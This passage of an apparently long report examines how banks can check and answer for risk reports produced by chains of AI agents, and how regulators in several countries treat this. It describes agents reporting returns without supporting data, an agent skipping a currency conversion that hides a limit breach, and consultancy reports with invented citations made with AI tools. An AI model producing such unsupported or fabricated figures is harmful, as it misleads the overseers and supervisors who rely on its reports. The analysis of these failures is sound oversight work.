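Indirect evidence suggests that user satisfaction is an unreliable check for errors. In *FINCOSMOS* (2026), which tests agents on developing trading strategies, a simulated user was satisfied with the result in 35 of 150 sessions, but program checks found a failure in all 35. In 29 of those sessions, the agent had not supplied the trades or prices needed to recalculate its reported returns. Although the user was simulated, a person who read only the summary would have had the same difficulty.

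Errors may also be harder to notice in a well-written report. An evaluator without access to the filings scored Singh and Pawar's reports for internal consistency on a scale of 1 to 5. Reports from the pipeline with the end check scored 4.44, even though they still contained most of the planted errors. Reports from the pipeline with handoff checks scored 3.93, partly because removing wrong numbers had left gaps.

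Errors are also rare enough to make reviewers complacent. If one figure in 50 is wrong, a reviewer who approves everything without looking will be right 98% of the time and will seldom find out about the errors.

People do better when they have a specific claim and its source in front of them. For *NumTrace*, a financial analyst compared a sample of the models' claims with the original filings. Of 14 claims about group totals that the automatic scoring had accepted, the analyst judged 11 wrong. The analyst also saw verdicts from two language models, which may have influenced some decisions.

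People's mistakes also seem to overlap less than models' do. Kohli found that human annotators were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, by the same measure that gave nine models 2.2 to 2.5. But the annotators were judging short pairs of sentences, and two colleagues in the same risk department may share more habits than those annotators did.

The bank would therefore get more from a reviewer who opens three contracts than from one who rereads the whole report. It can choose contracts from the groups whose totals are closest to a limit. A small error would change the conclusion for a group at 24.0%, but usually not for a group at 3%.

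### False alarms, delay and where to start

The largest burden is likely to be reviewers' time. In the test with 357 financial answers, the rule-based checks accepted 90 and either rejected or gave no verdict on the other 267, so a person would have had to review about three quarters of the answers. Of the 90 accepted answers, 21 were wrong.

The burden would be even worse in a pipeline that is usually right. Those rules rejected 71% of wrong answers and 39% of correct ones. If 20 figures out of 1,000 were wrong, they would raise about 14 useful alarms and 381 false ones at those rates. On the subtotals from company accounts, the rules rejected 98% of wrong answers and about 3% of correct ones, which would mean about 20 useful alarms and 33 false ones. Staff could investigate all 53 of those alarms, but with the 395 in the first case they would soon start ignoring them.

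Nearly every session in *FINCOSMOS* failed two strict completeness checks, so those checks could not distinguish the better agents from the worse ones.

Delay matters less for a monthly report. Singh and Pawar's three number checks added about 0.9 seconds in total. Xie and colleagues' layer took 49 to 114 seconds longer per task than agents checking themselves, and used up to four times as many tokens. Repeated correction by agents can also be expensive, as it was in the reflexive design for SEC filings.

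Simple rules in code use few enough resources to run at every handoff. Checks that use more should go where many later steps depend on the same output. Xie and colleagues found that, in two frameworks, a false claim that started at the coordinating agent spread to every agent, while one that started at an ordinary agent reached only 10% to 16% of them.

In the bank's pipeline, agent 2's table is the most important output to check. Comparing each row with the contract, the exchange rate and the ownership records would catch the skipped conversion and most of agent 1's mistakes. A check on agent 1's output would miss the skipped conversion, which happens after the first handoff. Singh and Pawar recommend checking that handoff first, but they planted all their errors before it.

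Code can then do agent 3's addition and division, and compare the result with the 25% limit before agent 4 writes anything. The finished text still needs a check, since agent 4 can add an unsupported statement or leave out a caveat even after every earlier check has passed.

This order is a starting point. The bank could process a few months of old reports, whose correct figures it already knows, and record where each material error first appears. If most of these errors are misread contracts, it should put its first reviewer after agent 1.

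## Who answers for a report that agents produced, and what do supervisors require?

Even if the 24.0% passes every check, the bank's exposure to the group is still 25.5% of Tier 1 capital, which is over the limit. The supervisor will expect a person to explain the wrong return.

### What banks have given agents to do

In January 2026 the Basel Committee described the use of AI for risk data as still in its early stages. That is probably still true, because most of the deployments that banks have made public are for other kinds of work. For example, *How FNBO uses agentic AI to investigate financial crime* (Crosman, 2026) reports that agents at FNBO, a bank in Omaha, research alerts about fraud, sanctions violations and money laundering. FNBO says the agents halve the time this takes, but that figure doesn't measure accuracy.

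Goldman Sachs has come closer to the bank example. CNBC reported in February that Goldman was building agents with the AI company Anthropic to account for trades and vet clients, but had not yet launched them. Xinhua's *Singapore unveils safeguards framework for AI agents in finance* (2026) reports that financial firms in Singapore have tested safeguards for agents in payments, treasury operations, wealth management and compliance reviews, though these tests are not evidence that agents do this work every day.

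Official statements are also mostly about what banks might do next. Goodwin's *OCC report signals AI governance guidance is on the horizon* (2026) quotes the OCC, the US supervisor of national banks, as expecting that banks "may consider expanding" their use of agents for material financial decisions. Alexander and Xiao (2026), in *An agentic bank?*, advised readers in October to be skeptical of banks' claims, because there is no clear definition of adoption and no good way to measure the return on it.

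Supervisors expect to find agents in use somewhere. *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (PYMNTS, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that US regulators had begun to ask about AI in routine examinations by June. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) cites people familiar with the matter who said that by October the regulators were also asking whether banks could control increasingly autonomous systems.

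None of this identifies a bank that uses agents to produce its risk reports. Some banks may already do so, since a bank has little reason to announce that agents compile its large-exposure return. Khatchadourian and Franco wrote in 2025 that financial institutions were using language models for regulatory reporting, but did not name any of them.

Public descriptions of what people still approve are even rarer. One comes from a supervisor, the OCC (2026), which used AI to help prepare its guidance for examiners on banks' use of AI. The OCC states in a footnote that a human reviewed, edited and approved the content, but it doesn't explain what the reviewer checked, or against what. An examiner would want that information about a bank's report.

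### Two reports with invented references

The best-documented AI errors in high-stakes reports come from consulting. Australia's employment department paid Deloitte about A$440,000 to review a computer system that helps penalise jobseekers who miss their obligations, and published the report in 2025. Chris Rudge, a welfare law researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited a nonexistent book under a colleague's name. The report also cited other works that did not exist and included a made-up quotation from a court judgment.

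In October 2025 the department published a corrected version with 127 references instead of 141 and a disclosure that Deloitte had used tools based on GPT-4o. Deloitte agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. The department said the recommendations had not changed. Deloitte did not describe the tools as a multi-agent system.

A month later The Independent, a news site in Newfoundland and Labrador, found false citations in the Canadian province's health workforce plan. The provincial government had paid Deloitte about C$1.6m for the plan. Some of the citations credited real researchers with papers they had not written. Deloitte stood by its recommendations and said it had used AI only to support a small number of citations.

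Both cases concern references rather than figures, but this doesn't show that AI gets figures right. Anybody can discover that a cited book doesn't exist, but a wrong loan amount is much less likely to be reported in a newspaper because nobody outside the bank can look up the sterling loan contract. In both cases, the client had accepted and published the report before an outsider found the errors.

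### Who signs

For a bank's risk report, responsibility starts with the board. The Basel Committee gives the board broad oversight of risk data, including getting assurance from management that the processes are sound. Management runs those processes and must keep the board informed. EU law similarly makes a bank's management body accountable for its governance and requires it to ensure the integrity of the accounting and financial reporting systems. So the directors who read "24.0%" are also responsible for the systems and processes that produced it.

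Britain goes further by requiring a large bank, under the Senior Managers Regime, to make one named senior manager responsible for the production and integrity of its financial information and regulatory reporting. If the bank breaks a rule in that manager's area, regulators can fine the manager personally, provided they show that the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent the breach.

A British senior manager may delegate work, but must take reasonable steps to choose an appropriate person and oversee that person effectively. An agent isn't a person, so on a natural reading a manager can't delegate work to it, and can only use it or delegate to someone who uses it.

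Regulators can hold a bank executive personally responsible for overseeing outsourced technology. In 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers' records to a new platform, which another company in the same group had built and was running, and many customers lost access to their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 because he had not done enough to make sure that this supplier was ready.

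In the United States, the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company certify each quarterly and annual report under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. They state that they have reviewed the report, that to their knowledge it contains no untrue statement of a material fact, and that they are responsible for the company's internal controls. An officer who knowingly certifies a report that doesn't meet the requirements risks up to ten years in prison, or twenty if the false certification was wilful. The certification requirement covers reports filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission, so it would not apply to a risk report that only the board sees.

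None of these regimes makes the signatory guarantee every number. The British test is whether the signatory took reasonable steps, and the American certificate depends on what the officer knew. This makes the lineage record useful to the signatory as well as the auditor. A finance chief who can show that a program compared agent 2's table with the contracts every month is in a much better position than one who can only say that the report looked fine. Regulators have not published a decision on a case like this one, so how much checking of an agent's work would count as reasonable is still a matter of interpretation.

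The bank and its officers remain responsible for a report that agents produce, because the law places the duty on them however the work is done. An agent couldn't take over that duty, since it has no money to pay a fine and no career to lose. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was, in effect, responsible for its own actions. The chatbot had given a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares, and the tribunal ordered the airline to pay. The case was a small consumer claim and doesn't bind banking supervisors, but a supervisor seems unlikely to be more sympathetic.

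The same applies to a model that another company runs. CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports that Singapore holds institutions accountable for AI that third parties develop, operate or provide. If a supplier updates the model behind agent 2 and the new version skips conversions more often, the bank is accountable for the resulting errors.

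Legal responsibility can therefore be clear even when the technical cause isn't. In the earlier example, three agents each rounded a loan and together hid the breach, but no single agent made the decisive mistake. The bank still filed a wrong return, and the manager responsible for returns would have to explain it.

### What the rules would ask of agent 2

None of the following rules and guidelines mentions a case like agent 2's currency conversion, so what they would require of it is interpretation.

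The Basel Committee published BCBS 239 in 2013, long before banks had language models, and the text distinguishes automated processes from manual ones. The Committee allows human intervention where a step needs professional judgement, but prefers more automation for many other processes to reduce the risk of error. A bank that uses a manual workaround should document why it is appropriate, how much the accuracy of the data depends on it, and how the bank will reduce its impact.

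Agent 2 fits neither category well. The conversion is automated, but its result can vary from month to month, as it might if a person did it, and the Committee hoped automation would reduce that kind of error. The cautious approach is to treat agent 2 as a manual workaround. The bank would then have to explain why it doesn't use ordinary code for the conversion, and it has no good reason to give. Using an agent to match borrowers to their parent companies is easier to justify, since names vary and ownership documents need reading.

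In its January newsletter, the Basel Committee also suggests compensating controls, meaning extra care with risk data when a bank knows that its aggregation has shortcomings. If the bank knew that agent 2 occasionally skipped a conversion, it might have someone compare every foreign-currency loan with its contract until it fixed the problem. The newsletter sets no new expectations, though, and compensating controls help only with known weaknesses.

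#### The American guidance

US regulators replaced their 15-year-old guidance on model risk in April. The new guidance, described in the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to produce estimates. It excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". It also excludes simple arithmetic, such as a spreadsheet calculation, and rule-based software that involves no such theories.

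The guidance therefore doesn't cover the conversion, whether agent 2 or ordinary code does it. Agent 2 falls under the exclusion for generative AI, and the code would only do simple arithmetic, which is outside the definition of a model. JPMorgan's value-at-risk model would have met that definition, but the group total of €255m does not. Even for models it covers, the guidance is not enforceable, and the OCC states that supervisors will not criticize a bank for departing from it.

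Banks still need controls for tools that the guidance excludes. Roval AI's *SR 26-2 lands* quotes a footnote under which a bank's own risk management and governance practices should determine those controls. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, took the same position in May, according to Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks*. For agent 2, the bank therefore has to choose suitable controls itself.

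In November the OCC gave its examiners a more specific framework, announced in *Super Intelligence* (2026), that covers generative and agentic AI. Following an executive order from this autumn, the OCC uses "super intelligence" for what it previously called artificial intelligence.

The OCC wants examiners to look at what could go wrong rather than at how sophisticated the technology is. It says, for example, that a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with internal drafts. Agent 2 cannot move money and its task is trivial, but its table determines whether the bank reports a breach. By the OCC's reasoning, it should probably get more scrutiny than agent 4, which writes the prose.

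Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarises the controls that examiners may consider, which include naming an owner for each use of AI, deciding which outputs need a person's approval, and tracking data lineage. Lineage includes new data created by prompts, outputs and logs, so agent 2's saved replies would count. Monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause material harm. If agent 2 converted correctly in 19 runs out of 20, its average would be good, but the one wrong conversion could still hide a breach.

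Nearly all of these points use "may" or "could". The framework is for examiners, and Morrison Foerster concludes that it creates no enforceable standards for banks.

#### Singapore

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) issued guidelines on AI risk in October. According to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026), they apply to every financial institution and every AI technology, in proportion to the risk, so they cover agent 2 whatever type of AI it is. Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* gives October 2027 as the start date for the requirements on oversight and risk management systems, and October 2028 for controls over the life cycle of an AI system. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS consults on proposed Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* records that the draft gave a 12-month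 transition period for all requirements, so banks now have longer to introduce the life cycle controls than MAS first proposed.

Waystone's *WCS Consultation MAS Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* (2026), a compliance consultancy's summary of the draft, lists data quality, human oversight, testing, change management, and "reproducibility/audit trails" as controls. It also suggests that firms check whether they have an inventory of all their uses of AI. Under controls like these, the bank would list agent 2, assess how much depends on it, retest it when the model changes, and keep enough of a record to account for April's €100m.

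MAS has separately published a white paper with industry on safeguards for agents while they run. Xinhua reports that its checkpoints verify and record an agent's proposed action before the agent takes it. These checkpoints resemble a handoff check, but they test whether the action is within the agent's mandate and risk limits. Agent 2 would pass because writing a table of loans is its job.

#### The EU AI Act

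The EU AI Act is the only one of these texts that imposes a statutory duty to keep logs. High-risk systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Their providers and users must normally keep the logs they control for at least six months.

Those duties almost certainly don't apply to the bank's pipeline. In lending, the high-risk category covers systems that assess the creditworthiness of individuals. Agent 2 handles existing loans to companies and doesn't assess anyone. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk lending systems from August 2026 to December 2027 at the latest, but the delay wouldn't affect an agent outside the category.

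Even if the duties did apply, they would not be enough to trace a figure. The logs have to help people identify risks and monitor the system, and a bank could meet that requirement with a list of runs and alerts that never connects the €100m to a contract. Six months of logs is also short for an auditor who arrives the following year, although other rules often require banks to keep records longer.

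### Are the existing rules enough?

| Text | Does it cover agent 2? | Can a supervisor enforce it? |
|---|---|---|
| BCBS 239 | Yes, as part of the aggregation process | Depends on the country |
| US model-risk guidance | No | No |
| OCC examiner framework | Yes | No |
| Singapore's AI guidelines | Yes | Not as law, but MAS considers them when it assesses a firm |
| EU AI Act, logging duties | Almost certainly not | Yes |

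Harker (2026), a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already have tools to make sure AI systems operate safely, although the AI-specific texts alone might suggest that agent 2 is practically unregulated. The OCC similarly tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk. State agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, have also adapted their examinations. Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that their umbrella group has published questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use.

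There is a good argument for leaving the rules as they are. The limit on large exposures applies whether a clerk, a spreadsheet or an agent adds up the loans, and BCBS 239 already expects the bank to explain any difference between its risk report and its ledger. A rule for agents would have to define an agent, and a bank could argue that its fixed monthly sequence is a workflow, not an agent. The definition might also be out of date within a year. The OCC expects to keep revising its framework for that reason.

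Others think the rules leave too much to the banks. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article, criticizes the guidance for leaving bankers to sort out agentic AI themselves. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* accepts that there is a gap but warns banks not to treat it as permission. Pape (2026) writes in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* that federal banking agencies spent the year excluding agentic AI from their guidance, while state attorneys general want Congress to do the opposite.

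The critics' argument is strongest for agent steps whose results can change from run to run, because each test is only a sample. If agent 2 skips the conversion in one run out of 20, a tester who runs it ten times has a 60% chance of seeing no mistake (0.95^10). To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%, the bank would need 299 independent runs without a failure, and it would have to repeat them whenever the model changed. Neither BCBS 239 nor the US guidance on model risk specifies a number of runs.

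Reid and colleagues add that testing each agent separately cannot ensure that the whole system is safe, and they found no established standards for governing multi-agent systems in 2025. Agent 3 could pass every test of its arithmetic and still report 24.0%. Existing rules can deal with some of this if the bank registers the four agents as one use of AI and tests the complete report, but the US guidance does not require this.

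It is also unclear what "reproducible" should mean for an agent. Supervisors might want a rerun to give the same answer, or they might only want to know what happened in April, which a bank can show by saving each prompt and reply. This record is cheaper and more useful for finding the skipped conversion, since a rerun can repeat the mistake.

Technology-neutral rules therefore seem good enough to determine who answers for the report, but not how much evidence that person needs before signing it. Supervisors could probably fill this gap without a new law, by stating that banks should leave fixed calculations to ordinary code and by giving an acceptable failure rate for the steps that need a model. The US agencies said in April that they would ask for comments on banks' use of generative and agentic AI, which would be a good time to propose both.
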